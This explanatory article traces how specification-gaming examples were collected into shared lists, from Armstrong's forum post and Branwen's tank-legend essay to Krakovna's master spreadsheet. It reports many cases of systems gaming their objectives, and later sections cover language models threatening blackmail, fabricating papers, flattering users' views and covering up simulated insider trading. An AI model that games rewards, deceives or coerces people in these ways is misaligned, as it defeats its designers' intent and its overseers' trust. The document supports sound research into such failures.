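# How examples of specification gaming were collected into shared lists and anthologies

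## What is specification gaming, and why did its examples go unrecorded?

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective given to an AI system without achieving the outcome its designer intended. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) gave the definition its standard wording in *Specification gaming*, an article for the AI company DeepMind. They illustrated it with two cases that don't involve computers, in which the stated goal left out something that mattered. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. A student who earns marks for correct homework answers can copy them from a classmate without learning the material.

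The designer of an AI system has to state the goal as something a computer can calculate. The early examples come from two kinds of system, both of which use a numerical score.

Reinforcement learning trains a system, usually called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function returns a number for what happened, and training makes the actions that led to high totals more likely. In the essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018), then a robotics researcher, describes a simple case in which a simulated arm has to bring its tip to a target. The reward depends only on the distance between the two and a small penalty for the controls applied. Irpan writes that the arm will do the right thing only if the reward function captures exactly what the designer wants.

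That is harder than it sounds, because a reward that matches the goal exactly is often useless for learning. If the designer rewards only the completed task, an untrained agent may never complete it by accident, and then it has nothing to learn from. So designers add partial credit, which practitioners call reward shaping. The agent then learns faster, but it may also get more reward from partial credit than from finishing the task.

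An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of candidate solutions with a fitness function, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats this over many generations. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) compare the fitness function to a horse breeder's decision to breed only the fastest animals. In their example, a legged robot's fitness is the distance it walks before it falls. Digital evolution, the wider field, also includes experiments with no fitness function, in which small programs compete for processor time or memory and biologists watch what develops.

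Fitness functions go wrong in the same way as rewards. In the early 1990s Karl Sims bred virtual creatures made of connected blocks and scored them by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve limbs or move like snakes, but he got tall, rigid creatures that scored well by falling over. Some of them somersaulted as they fell to cover more ground.

Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification rather than the learning algorithm. Finding a loophole is a good sign if the aim is to test whether an algorithm can find high-scoring behaviour, but not if the aim is to make a robot walk. They add that a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, so careful specification can matter more as algorithms improve.

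Specification gaming, in which a system scores well but produces the wrong outcome, differs from ordinary failure, which is much more common. Irpan describes an ordinary failure in which a simulated two-legged runner, rewarded for speed, learned to travel on its back. Running on its feet would have earned more reward, but training had got stuck on a poor solution. Victoria Krakovna's April 2018 post *Specification gaming examples in AI* excludes such failures by limiting the term to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions".

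The vocabulary has stayed fairly stable. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) still uses the DeepMind definition, and traces the near-synonym "reward hacking" to earlier work by Dario Amodei and colleagues. Researchers use "reward hacking" mostly for systems trained by reinforcement learning, including language models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it only for what a model learns from a faulty reward during training, and uses "specification gaming" when a trained model exploits a flaw in its task while in use. Two related terms are reward tampering, which means exploiting how a reward is implemented or computed, and goal misgeneralisation, in which a system pursues a wrong goal in new situations although its training objective was correct.

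### The boat race

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that the company had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress round the course.

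OpenAI's researchers knew how CoastRunners was scored when they included it in an internal set of racing games for measuring reinforcement learning systems. They assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. This was reasonable, because the targets lie along the route and a boat that races should hit plenty of them.

The trained agent steered into an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle there instead of finishing the race. It repeatedly knocked over three targets, timing each pass to arrive just as they reappeared. It also repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. It still scored higher than is possible by completing the course normally, and on average 20 percent higher than human players.

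A boat that finishes the course can hit only so many targets, but one that circles three reappearing targets can keep scoring for as long as it circles. According to the post, the game worked properly, counting points by its own rules, and the mistake was to treat those points as a measure of racing.

Someone who saw only the benchmark score would have concluded that the agent was 20% better than people at a racing game. They would have had to watch the boat to learn otherwise. Gaming is easy to miss partly because it produces a good score, and people are more likely to investigate a bad one. For this reason, Lehman and colleagues advise anyone who trains systems in simulation to watch the solutions regularly.

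### Why such results seldom reached print

OpenAI put the boat race on its blog, with a video. Researchers in digital evolution had been running into such behaviour since at least the early 1990s, but most cases had no such record. Lehman and colleagues say that experienced people in the field all knew about these cases, and give three reasons why researchers had not written them up.

One reason is that surprise is subjective. A paper reports what a system did, and many scientists think whether the experimenter expected it doesn't belong there. Surprise also fades quickly, since people overestimate how predictable an event was once they know the outcome. Irpan, for example, was annoyed by the post about the boat race when it appeared, because its point, that a misspecified reward leads to strange behaviour, seemed "blindingly obvious" to him. He changed his mind only when he was looking for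 illustrations for his own essay and found that the boat was still the most compelling video of the problem. A researcher who expects colleagues or reviewers to react as Irpan first did has little reason to write the result up.

The results were also very often irrelevant to the research question. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to study how neural networks lose old knowledge when they learn something new. They evolved networks that had to learn, within a lifetime, which objects were food and which were poison, and they reshuffled the answers every generation so that networks could not inherit them. Some networks scored very well with almost no internal connections and ignored most of their sensor input. The experimenters had been presenting food and poison in strict alternation, so a network could do perfectly by reversing whatever had happened last. These runs were of little use to a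 study of forgetting, because the networks did not need to remember which objects were food. The experimenters randomised the order, and the problem went away.

The third reason is that academic papers conventionally present the final, successful experiments as if they were the only ones, and reviewers often penalize authors who do otherwise. Irpan makes much the same complaint about reinforcement learning, where researchers get mostly negative results but find it easy to write a story around positive ones and hard to write one around the rest. The two fields overlap only partly, so the agreement is some evidence for this explanation.

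Researchers who found a loophole then naturally closed it, which removed the behaviour from the experiment and, with it, what evidence there was. Sims changed his simulation so that each creature had time to settle under gravity before scoring began. A reader who saw only that rule could tell that it stops creatures from gaining an advantage by falling, but not whether any creature had ever done so, let alone turned somersaults.

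These explanations come from people with long experience of the field, but nobody had counted how many such results went unpublished. Lehman and colleagues suggest that future work survey how often practitioners are surprised. They overstate the case when they write that the phenomenon is "nowhere to be found in the academic literature". Such results were probably seldom published, but the introduction to their own paper cites several papers that had reported unexpected results. One of these, from 1999, presents the problem as useful in its title, "Evolutionary algorithms as fitness function debuggers". In reinforcement learning, a 2017 paper on stacking Lego bricks with a robot arm reported that the arm had learned to tip a brick over instead of lifting it, because the reward measured the height of the brick's underside.

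### What a spoken story loses

Examples left out of papers spread by word of mouth. Researchers told them in their research groups and at conferences, and used them as comic relief in talks. Irpan's essay records three that he heard this way, and they show how much of the story a listener gets.

A coworker was training an agent to move around a room. The episode ended, with no penalty, if the agent left the room. Penalties inside were plentiful and rewards were hard to get, so the agent learned to leave and end with a score of zero. A friend was training a simulated arm to reach a point above a table, but had defined the point relative to the table and had not fixed the table in place. The arm learned to slam the table until it fell over, and the target happened to land next to the end of the arm. A researcher giving a talk described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to hammer in a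 nail and was rewarded for how far the nail went in. The hand punched the nail. When the researcher added a reward for picking up the hammer, the hand picked it up and threw it at the nail.

Irpan says that the accounts are secondhand, that he has seen no video of any of them, and that he believes them because similar things have happened to him. That may be a good enough reason for Irpan, who has years of failed training runs to compare them with, but an outsider has much less basis for judging them. The sources are a coworker, a friend and a speaker, all unnamed. The stories omit the learning algorithm, the reward formula and the number of training runs, so readers can't tell whether the arm hit the table every time or once in a hundred attempts. They can't check, either, because Irpan names no paper for these three examples, although a note he added to the essay in June 2018 asks readers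 who want to cite an example to cite the paper it came from.

Details shift even when a written original exists. OpenAI described targets, but Irpan has the boat collecting "powerups" that help it finish faster, and Krakovna and colleagues have it hitting green blocks. Their version also calls the points a shaping reward given to the agent, which could suggest that the trainers designed the bonus themselves. In the original post, the points are the game's own scoring, which the trainers adopted. The difference is small but bears on what the designers got wrong, and a reader can settle it by opening the post, which isn't possible for the table example.

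Spoken stories also reach few people. Lehman and colleagues particularly wanted to reach the biologists who dismissed digital evolution as "only a simulation". Researchers in the field used to answer them with anecdotes about evolved programs that had found ways around their makers' intentions, but these were not very convincing when they were hearsay. Lehman and colleagues suspect that some stories were lost altogether as the people who knew them retired.

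Two written collections of such material appeared in spring 2018. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* is an anthology of first-hand accounts that its organisers gathered through an open call to researchers in the field. The other is the master list, a public spreadsheet that Krakovna launched in April with *Specification gaming examples in AI* to combine examples from several earlier lists.

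## Who kept lists before 2018?

Krakovna took much of the master list from people who had already been collecting examples. In *Specification gaming examples in AI* she thanked Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan, and the spreadsheet's credit column also lists Stuart Armstrong. Armstrong collected examples to get people thinking about how AI could go wrong, Branwen while trying to trace an old story, and Irpan to explain why his field was hard.

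### Armstrong's thread

Stuart Armstrong's *Examples of AI's behaving badly* (2015) is a short post on LessWrong, a forum where users often discuss AI risk. It lists six items after one line of introduction, with no headings or categories. The shortest item is a single sentence about an algorithm that pauses Tetris so that it never loses.

Two items come from reinforcement learning. Randløv and Alstrøm wanted a system to ride a simulated bicycle to a particular place. They rewarded it for progress towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in tiny circles. David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded a soccer robot for touching the ball, since possession matters in soccer, and the robot stood beside the ball and "vibrated" against it. An older item concerns Eurisko, a program by Doug Lenat that invented its own rules of thumb and scored them for usefulness. One rule did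 nothing useful, but its score kept climbing because it found the highest-scoring ideas in the program and entered itself as their creator.

One of the remaining two items is about the video game Elite Dangerous, in which computer-controlled ships appeared with extremely powerful weapons. The other is about programs that classified gender from photographs of irises and may have been detecting mascara. The news about the game dates from 2016 and the iris paper from 2017, so Armstrong must have kept adding to the post.

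Readers supplied more cases in the comments. One had worked with a school timetabling program that was supposed to minimise walking between two buildings a kilometre apart. Somebody had forgotten to enter the cafeteria's distances, so the program treated it as zero metres from everywhere. It routed every transfer through the cafeteria, which brought the calculated walking distance to zero. Other readers offered human cases, such as the bounty on cobras in British India that supposedly led people to breed cobras.

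One reader checked Armstrong's examples and objected to only two. According to the reader, the weapons came from a networking bug, with no sign that any system had learned to exploit it, and the mascara case was a problem with the data. Both examples stayed in the post, and the weapons example was later added to the master list.

Another reader contributed "an old story" about a neural network that the military had trained to recognise tanks. Others soon asked whether anyone had a source for it.

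### Where the tank story came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, told a typical version of the tank story in 2008. In it, US Army researchers took 200 photographs, half of camouflaged tanks among trees and half of trees alone. They trained a network on half of each group, and it classified all the others correctly. When the Pentagon tested the network on its own photographs, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

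Yudkowsky said he had never found the original source of the neural net tank story. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, thought the story would be a useful example for AI safety if it had a source, but he and several others searched for more than half a decade without finding one. His *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* came from a more determined search, which he seems to have done largely in 2017. It reproduces dozens of retellings, going back to the early 1990s, and two recollections of work in the 1960s.

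The retellings contradict each other on almost every detail. Depending on the version, the network has to find tanks in a forest, tell American tanks from Russian ones, or tell real tanks from plywood ones. People discover its mistake within hours, during a demonstration to the military, or when robot tanks start firing on hazy days. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, blamed two rolls of film that had been developed differently. The tanks appear under cloud in Yudkowsky's version and in sunshine in Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's.

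Authors who cited a source for the story usually chose a recent one, often Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of AI, and the citations went no further back. The Dreyfus brothers called the story a "legend" in a 1992 article, but Hubert left out that word when he repeated it in a book the same year.

Branwen traces the tank story to the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who told Yudkowsky in a 2013 email that it came from a remark he had made. Fredkin wrote that he had heard a talk in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier about training a network to detect tanks. At the end, he stood up and said that the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, so the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not say that anyone had confirmed this.

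Branwen thinks the talk was about a 1962–63 project at Philco-Ford, in which Laveen Kanal and his colleague N. C. Randall worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that the project worked well enough that the Army agency funding it classified the final reports. The paper the group published in 1964 mentions no failure. An earlier report by the group describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the images, which would have left the network little chance to make the mistake Fredkin suspected.

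On this account, people who had heard Fredkin's question repeated it until it was being told as a finding. The team could not publish its classified results and soon lost its funding, so nobody corrected the rumour. Later tellers had to make up how the researchers discovered the error and why the pictures differed, which would explain why the versions vary so much on those points. Dreyfus then fixed the story's form by putting it in print.

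This is plausible, but it depends on a memory half a century old, and Fredkin's email does not name the speaker. Branwen has a stronger case that the story as usually told is not real, because the versions can't all be true and none can be traced to a record. It is harder to show that no early military network ever learned brightness, since secret work leaves few public traces. Branwen replies that other such projects should have produced reports that have since been declassified, though his own searches mostly found papers about chemical storage tanks.

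### Should people tell it anyway?

Many people who doubted the story told it anyway. Neil Fraser wrote in 1998 that it might be apocryphal but that this "doesn't really matter", because it illustrated the biggest problem with neural networks so well. That is a reasonable defence for using the story to explain how a network could learn the wrong thing, but not for using it as evidence that networks do.

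Branwen objects even to using the story for teaching. He argues that fiction already has too much influence on discussions of AI risk, and that students can't learn from a myth how common or serious the problem is. He says it doesn't help researchers either, because people who build tools for diagnosing faulty networks need real faults to test them on. He also worries that the story makes people complacent by suggesting that neural networks are toys whose failures are funny and easy to spot. This last objection is weaker because it also applies to true stories, and many of the cases he recommends instead are at least as funny.

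A documented case can also be distorted, but a reader can correct it by checking the source. Branwen's example is a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. In 2017, a writer presented the flaw as an accident. According to the original paper, published in 2016, the researchers trained the bad classifier on purpose to test whether an explanation tool could help people detect the flaw.

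Branwen offers real cases of biased data to replace the tank story. The closest match comes from Thomas Dietterich, whose student workers photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol. They photographed one box at a time, and each box held a single class. Bubbles in the alcohol formed different patterns on different days, and the classifier learned to identify the classes from the bubbles rather than the insects. In a competition to identify fish from photographs, one entrant's network could predict the category from the boat on which the picture was taken.

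Branwen marks some other cases as only possible examples. For instance, the press reported that a skin cancer classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph. But dermatologists measure the lesions that worry them, so a ruler may be a useful clue in practice too. He adds that researchers caught most of his cases with ordinary tests on held-out data, and that these cases arguably don't match the tank story at all.

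### "Alternative Examples"

By this point Branwen had come to think that biased data, the problem in the tank story, was a lesser danger than a wrong objective. The damage from biased data tends to be self-limiting, because a system's errors in use provide new examples it can learn from, but collecting more data doesn't correct a wrong objective. He therefore closes the essay with a section on faulty objectives called "Alternative Examples", which is the part of the page that the master list credits.

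Branwen writes in his introduction that he knows of no particularly comprehensive list apart from the anthology of digital evolution, and that he will give a few examples he has found or remembers. He can't have written this before the anthology appeared in spring 2018, and several entries come from papers published in 2019, so the list that Krakovna drew on in April 2018 was shorter. Branwen's list now has just under thirty bullet points, some of which contain several cases.

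The list has no subheadings and is in neither alphabetical nor chronological order. Related cases sometimes share a bullet point. One covers simulated walkers that fall over or exploit errors in the physics, and another covers two circuits designed by evolutionary algorithms. Some entries are a single line, such as the one about a simulated self-driving car that was rewarded for speed and learned to spin in circles. Others run to several paragraphs and quote the original paper at length.

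The entries vary widely. The earliest dates from 1945, when George Stigler calculated the cheapest diet that would meet a person's nutritional needs, without considering whether anyone would want to eat it. In another, a language model trained on human ratings began to produce obscenities after a programming error reversed the sign of its reward overnight. In an example involving animals, trainers rewarded dolphins for bringing them rubbish and dead seagulls from their tank, and the dolphins learned to make rubbish and hunt live seagulls.

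The list grew out of a complaint about sourcing, and its own sourcing is uneven. Most entries name a paper, but one is based on a Hacker News comment. Another, about a NASA mission planner that maximized days of survival by killing two thirds of the crew, is credited only to a username. Branwen also copies the three stories that Irpan heard from other researchers, but keeps Irpan's admission that they are secondhand.

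### Irpan, Olsson and AI Impacts

Irpan's essay of 14 February 2018 is about why deep reinforcement learning, which combines reinforcement learning with large neural networks, so often fails. Difficult reward functions are one of several reasons he gives. He did not set out to make a list, but he illustrates this reason with the boat race, the tipped Lego brick, the three spoken stories and two cases from outside games and robotics.

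In one of them, researchers at the software company Salesforce trained a model to summarise text, rewarding it according to ROUGE, an automatic measure of how much a summary shares words and phrases with one written by a person. The model got the highest ROUGE score of the models they compared, but its summaries broke down into fragments, and they chose a different model. In the other, an evolutionary algorithm designed a circuit that stopped working properly without a logic gate that was connected to nothing.

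Irpan wrote that he was sick of the popular hypothetical stories about a superhuman AI that turns everything into paperclips, because real examples "happen all the time". He drew his examples from what he happened to read, mostly recent papers from Berkeley, Google Brain, DeepMind and OpenAI, and apologised for missing older work.

Olsson's collection is the hardest to describe. Krakovna thanked her for collecting and contributing examples but gave no title or link. In *Specification Gaming Examples*, a 2024 copy of the master list, Olsson shares credit for two entries. One is Eurisko's false claim of authorship. The other is a simulated four-legged robot that was supposed to carry a ball on its back but dropped it into a leg joint and wiggled across the floor with the ball wedged there. Those entries link to Armstrong's thread and Branwen's page. Olsson's collection may have been a private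 file, and its size and date are unknown.

The copy does not credit *Examples of AI systems producing unconventional solutions* (2018), which the research group AI Impacts published three days before Irpan's essay. AI Impacts called the list "highly incomplete" but defined its scope as unexpected solutions of any kind, whether they came from a badly specified goal or from successful optimisation. A surprising solution that did exactly what the designer wanted would therefore qualify.

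### What the lists lacked

These lists had no common format, so anyone who wanted to use them together had to reconcile them first. For the soccer robot, for example, Armstrong cites a personal communication to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which a reader can't look up, while Branwen cites a 1999 paper that reports the case. Armstrong and Branwen cite the same paper for the bicycle, but Armstrong says it circled near the start and Branwen says it circled the goal.

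The early lists shared no test for what to include. Armstrong's theme was misbehaviour, which was loose enough that his list included a networking bug. Branwen used five overlapping terms, including "reward hacking" and "perverse instantiation", without defining the category they described. Irpan came closest to a criterion when he remarked in passing that, to him, reward hacking implies a clever solution that earns more reward than the one the designer had in mind. He did not use this to decide which examples to include.

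There was also no regular way to add a case. Armstrong's readers could post a comment, but he never added the timetabling program from the comments to his list. Branwen wrote that people could perhaps make suggestions, and Irpan's essay was a finished piece of writing.

When the anthology appeared, Armstrong wrote a second post, *The many ways AIs behave badly*, to draw attention to it. He later added a note at the top saying that Krakovna was now maintaining a centralised list.

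## How was the master list assembled and kept up?

The master list was a public spreadsheet with a row for each example. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, announced it on her blog on 2 April 2018 and posted the same text to LessWrong as *Specification gaming examples in AI*. She wanted the list to be comprehensive and up to date so that people could use it to research and discuss AI safety.

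By Krakovna's later count, the list had 30 examples at launch. The post linked to an online form where anyone could submit missing examples, and Krakovna decided which ones to add.

### What a row contains

*Specification Gaming Examples*, the 2024 copy of the master list, has eight columns. This is its row on the virtual creatures that Karl Sims bred for speed:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Evolved creatures - falling |
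| Description | "Creatures bred for speed grow really tall and generate high velocities by falling over" |
| Video / Image | Link to a YouTube video |
| Authors | Sims, 1994 |
| Original source | *Evolved Virtual Creatures* |
| Original source link | Link to the paper on Sims's website |
| Source / Credit | Lehman et al, 2018 / Janelle Shane |
| Source link | Link to the anthology |

The sheet lists an example's original source separately from the credit for supplying it. Here the original source is Sims's paper, and the credit goes to the anthology and to Janelle Shane, who writes about the odd mistakes of AI systems. The description doesn't mention the somersaults or that Sims changed his simulation to stop creatures from scoring by falling. Readers have to follow the links for more detail.

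Every row in the copy names an original source and links to it. This may be why the sheet has none of the three stories that Irpan heard from other researchers, although Branwen had copied them onto his page. The source doesn't have to be a paper. One row relies on a tweet from someone who connected a neural network to a robot vacuum cleaner, rewarded it for speed and penalised it for hitting the bumper sensors. The network learned to drive the robot backwards, because the robot had no bumpers on the back. Of the 62 rows, 28 also link to a picture or video.

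The rows vary in how much they cover. One row describes four exploits that OpenAI's agents found in a game of hide-and-seek, while Sims's creatures take up three rows. The 62 rows come from about 50 separate works, so the total depends partly on how Krakovna and her contributors divided the material.

### Ten hours of work

Around the end of 2019, Krakovna wrote a short retrospective on the list. She gave most of the credit to the people who had compiled the earlier lists or sent in examples, since they had done the hard work of finding and summarising the cases. Her own part was to put the entries into a common format, clarify or shorten some of the summaries, and decide whether each case was specification gaming or simply a surprising behaviour. She estimated she had spent about ten hours in total creating and maintaining the list.

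The list had 50 examples by then, so ten hours averages twelve minutes each. That is enough time to tidy a summary and consider whether the example belongs on the list, but not to read many of the papers closely. Krakovna presumably knew some of the cases already, but she must have relied largely on her contributors to describe the rest correctly.

The entries were only lightly edited and still differ a good deal in style. The one about the program that paused Tetris is eleven words long. Another takes more than a hundred words to explain how digital organisms evolved to "play dead" whenever a researcher tested how fast they reproduced. According to an entry on a simulated running robot, the algorithm exploited the reward for speed, "resulting in overflow error and visual hilarity". Several entries consist mostly of quotations from the original papers.

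### Fast growth, then very little

Twenty of the 50 examples had come in through the form since the launch. Publicity seems to have helped. A comment on *Specification gaming examples in AI* at the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, mentions a number of new submissions after "recent attention". In April 2020 Krakovna and colleagues put the total at around 60, so the list had doubled in two years.

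The 2024 copy has only 62. Someone stored that file in April 2024 but may have downloaded it earlier. Its top row links to a similar list of goal misgeneralisation examples, which DeepMind (2022) publicised that October, so the download probably dates from late 2022 or later. Either way, the list had hardly grown for at least two years.

Of the 62 examples, ten come from sources dated 2019, none from 2020 and one from 2021. People may have stopped sending in new cases, or Krakovna may have stopped adding them.

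At least one late addition was an older case. It concerns CycleGAN, which researchers trained to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back. Its score depended on how closely the recovered photograph matched the original, and it hid information about the photograph in the map, where people couldn't see it. The paper came out in 2017, but the row cites a news article from 31 December 2018, so Krakovna must have added, or at least revised, the row well after the launch.

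### Who supplied the examples

The credit column makes it possible to count where the 62 entries came from:

| Origin | Entries |
|---|---|
| The anthology | 14 |
| Gwern Branwen | 10 |
| Alex Irpan | 2 |
| Stuart Armstrong | 2 |
| Fifteen other named people | 22 |
| Anonymous form submissions | 4 |
| A Tumblr blog and conference talks | 2 |
| No credit | 6 |

The anthology's count includes two entries whose credit is blank but whose original source is listed as the anthology. The table lists Catherine Olsson's two shared entries under Branwen and Armstrong.

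On this count, the earlier collections supplied 28 entries and other contributors supplied another 28. This understates the earlier collections' contribution, because the column usually records only one of the places where an example had appeared. The sheet includes five of the six items in Armstrong's original post but credits him with only two. It credits Branwen with the bicycle and the soccer robot, and nobody with the Tetris program. The boat race has no credit either, although it was in Irpan's essay.

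Krakovna also kept drawing on Branwen's page after the launch. At least four of his ten entries must have been added later, because they describe work from 2019. One is about a robot that was supposed to stack two blocks so that one touched a sensor on the wall. The robot found a precise way to press an object against the sensor that kept the sensor active after contact ended.

The 22 entries from other named people came from only 15 contributors. Jan Leike supplied five, Rohin Shah three, Alex Meiburg two and the rest one each. Leike, Ramana Kumar and Matthew Rahtz, who supplied seven entries between them, also co-wrote DeepMind's 2020 article with Krakovna.

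Some contributors reported their own work. Peter Vamplew supplied a case from a paper he published in 2004, about a Lego robot that he rewarded for staying on a track. The robot, which could turn left, turn right or go forward, learned to reverse along a straight section by alternating left and right turns, because this was easier than following the track round a curve. David Ha supplied a case in which an agent trained inside a learned imitation of a video game and found ways of moving that stopped the imitation's monsters from firing at it. These contributors know much more about what happened than someone who has read a summary, though they are not independent observers.

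### New fields and language models

Krakovna later thanked Vamplew for helping to write "more structured and informative descriptions for the examples". An undated web page titled *Goal Misgeneralisation* appears to contain a copy of the rewritten list. Despite its title, the page opens with Krakovna's introduction to specification gaming and lists 69 examples of it, the newest from 2023.

Each full entry now lists the intended goal, the behaviour and the misspecified goal separately, instead of giving a single description. For Sims's creatures, the intended goal is a body shape that moves fast, and the misspecified goal is to maximise velocity. Readers of the older row had to work out that difference themselves.

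Some entries also became clearer. The older list described how an evolutionary algorithm designed a circuit that needed a disconnected logic gate, but not what the circuit was for. The rewritten entry explains that the circuit was supposed to recognise audio tones. The algorithm scored each design by how much its average output voltage differed between a 1 kHz input and a 10 kHz input. Another entry described a reimplementation of the Go program AlphaGo that learned to pass forever, and the new version adds that the game was tic-tac-toe.

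At least one entry became inaccurate. In the older list, it described a game in which creatures could gain energy by suffocating themselves. The newer page keeps the title but describes creatures that survived by eating their own offspring, which is the behaviour in a different entry. The mistake could have come from the rewriting or from whoever copied the list.

The page has nine entries that weren't in the 2024 copy. Two of the copy's entries, the backwards vacuum cleaner and the networks that exploited the alternating order of food and poison, are missing, with no reason given. Three of the additions come from outside language modelling. An image generator trained to follow prompts responded to a request for five tigers by producing the words "five tigers". A program searching for molecules that would bind to particular proteins found unrealistic ones that scored well. A simulated walker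 learned to reach its target speed on one leg.

The other six additions concern language models. The older copy already had one such case, a model that wrote obscenities after a programming error, so the total is seven. Salesforce's summariser, from Irpan's essay, was also an old case, but it was missing from the 2024 copy.

The remaining five are from 2022 and 2023. Two are about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insisted to a user that 16 December 2022 was still in the future and, in a separate incident, threatened someone with blackmail. A third is about Galactica, which Meta built to help scientists write papers. It made up papers and sometimes attributed them to real authors. The other two are based on a 2023 paper in which Perez and colleagues found that language models tended to agree with a user's views, and that larger models and those trained on human feedback more often said they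 were willing to pursue dangerous goals such as gaining power.

The three-part format doesn't fit some of these cases well. Galactica's misspecified goal is "Assist scientists in writing papers", which is almost the same as its intended goal and isn't a score anyone could train a model on. Bing's is to predict the most likely next word, which is a real training objective, but the entry doesn't explain how threatening a user would serve it.

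This version has no source later than 2023, so it predates the reports since late 2024 of reasoning models exploiting flaws in their tasks. The list was still open to such cases in March 2026. Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database* includes Krakovna's blog post as it stood that month, with a link to the spreadsheet and a request that readers submit missing examples through the form.

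### Why people used it

In her retrospective, Krakovna wrote that far more people had used the list than she expected. She thought this was because it was "fun, standardized, up-to-date, comprehensive, and collaborative".

She had seen many people post their favourite examples on Twitter, and concluded that outreach works better when the material is fun and easy to engage with. She thought a standard spreadsheet was easier to refer to than the earlier lists. Submissions from readers helped keep it current and complete, and gave contributors some sense of ownership. One LessWrong user replied that before the list existed, they had to think of an example in the middle of a conversation and couldn't be sure it had really happened, but that now they had real cases and could point to the original source.

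Krakovna's explanations were guesses, but we can roughly check them against the earlier lists. How fun the examples were can't explain why people preferred the master list to Branwen's and Irpan's, since many of the examples were the same. The format and the submission form are more likely explanations because they were new. Her position at DeepMind may also have helped, though she does not mention it.

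The list was more up to date in 2019 than for some time afterwards, and it was never fully comprehensive. The 2024 copy, for instance, lacks the NASA mission planner example listed on Branwen's page, though Krakovna may have left it out because it was credited only to a username. Readers could suggest examples but could not edit the sheet, and another LessWrong user thought it might one day become a wiki.

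Krakovna was most struck by how much use people had got from about ten hours of work, and she wondered whether AI safety had other "low hanging fruit" like this. DeepMind set up its list of goal misgeneralisation examples the same way, as a public spreadsheet with an open invitation to submit cases.

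## What counts as an example, and how are examples sorted?

Krakovna wrote in her launch post that a solution on the master list had to satisfy the stated objective, fail the designer's intent and be clearly a hack rather than just a poor solution. She admitted that the category was "somewhat vague", but a solution did not qualify just because it was surprising.

An outcome qualified for the anthology if it surprised the experimenter, which Lehman and colleagues define as differing significantly from what the experimenter expected based on intuition, experience or theory. A system can therefore qualify even when it does exactly what its designer wanted. In one example, researchers rewarded digital organisms for following a trail of nutrients and penalised them for stepping off it. The organisms couldn't sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best of them to take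 one step past the end. One organism evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end.

Conversely, the master list includes unsurprising gaming. One row describes a general weakness of systems that plan with a learned model of the world. They tend to choose plans that rely on whatever the model represents worst, so the plans are unrealistic.

The anthology groups its stories under misspecified fitness functions, unintended debugging, exceeded expectations and convergence with biology. *Specification Gaming Examples*, the 2024 copy of the master list, has 14 entries from the anthology, seven about misspecified fitness functions and seven about bugs. None comes from the other two groups, so Krakovna's conditions did filter out the successes.

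*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a sequel to the anthology, and Lehman, Clune and Krakovna are among its authors. It collects 26 anecdotes from across machine learning. The authors again looked for surprising behaviour, but they wanted cases that turned up while researchers were working on something else. They therefore left out most staged tests of whether a model will deceive or coerce people, including one in which a model traded on inside information in a simulated company and then covered it up.

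### Robots and circuits that did the job

Adrian Thompson evolved the circuit that needed a disconnected logic gate. After 5,000 generations it could distinguish its two signals perfectly, but it worked only at the lab's temperature and relied on manufacturing quirks of the chip on which it had evolved.

Lehman and colleagues put Thompson's circuit under "Unexpected, Yet Valid, Solutions", while Krakovna listed it as specification gaming. Either choice is defensible, depending on what Thompson wanted. The circuit did separate two signals on the chip in front of him, so it was a valid solution if that was all he wanted. But if he wanted a design that someone could copy onto another chip and use in a warmer room, the circuit scored well and was useless. The temperature problem is therefore a good reason to call it gaming, but the row on the master list leaves that out. The row mentions the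 disconnected logic gate and "peculiarities of the hardware", which are weaker reasons because a circuit that needs an odd part can still work.

Another case from the anthology, a robot arm with a disabled gripper, is hard to classify for a different reason. Ecarlat and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to collect as many ways as possible for an arm to move a small box around a table. In a follow-up experiment, they stopped the gripper from opening and closing, and expected that the arm could only push the box clumsily. The algorithm found that the arm could force the gripper's fingers open by hitting the box in a certain way, then hold the box and carry it around.

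This arm achieved the intended goal but got around a restriction on how to reach it, so the case is gaming only if the designer's intent covers the means. The definition leaves this open, but Krakovna and colleagues later used "task specification" broadly enough to include the training environment as well as the reward. On that reading, the experimenters misspecified the task when they assumed that a disabled gripper would stay shut.

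The anthology pairs the gripper with a simulated arm called OSCAR-6, which had to reach a point in mid-air. A change to the simulator had accidentally disabled its main motor. Evolution took five times as long as before, but the arm learned to swing its elbow slowly away from the target and whip it back, which turned the whole robot. Because the motor was not disabled on purpose, the arm's solution didn't get around a deliberate restriction, which may be why OSCAR-6 isn't on the master list.

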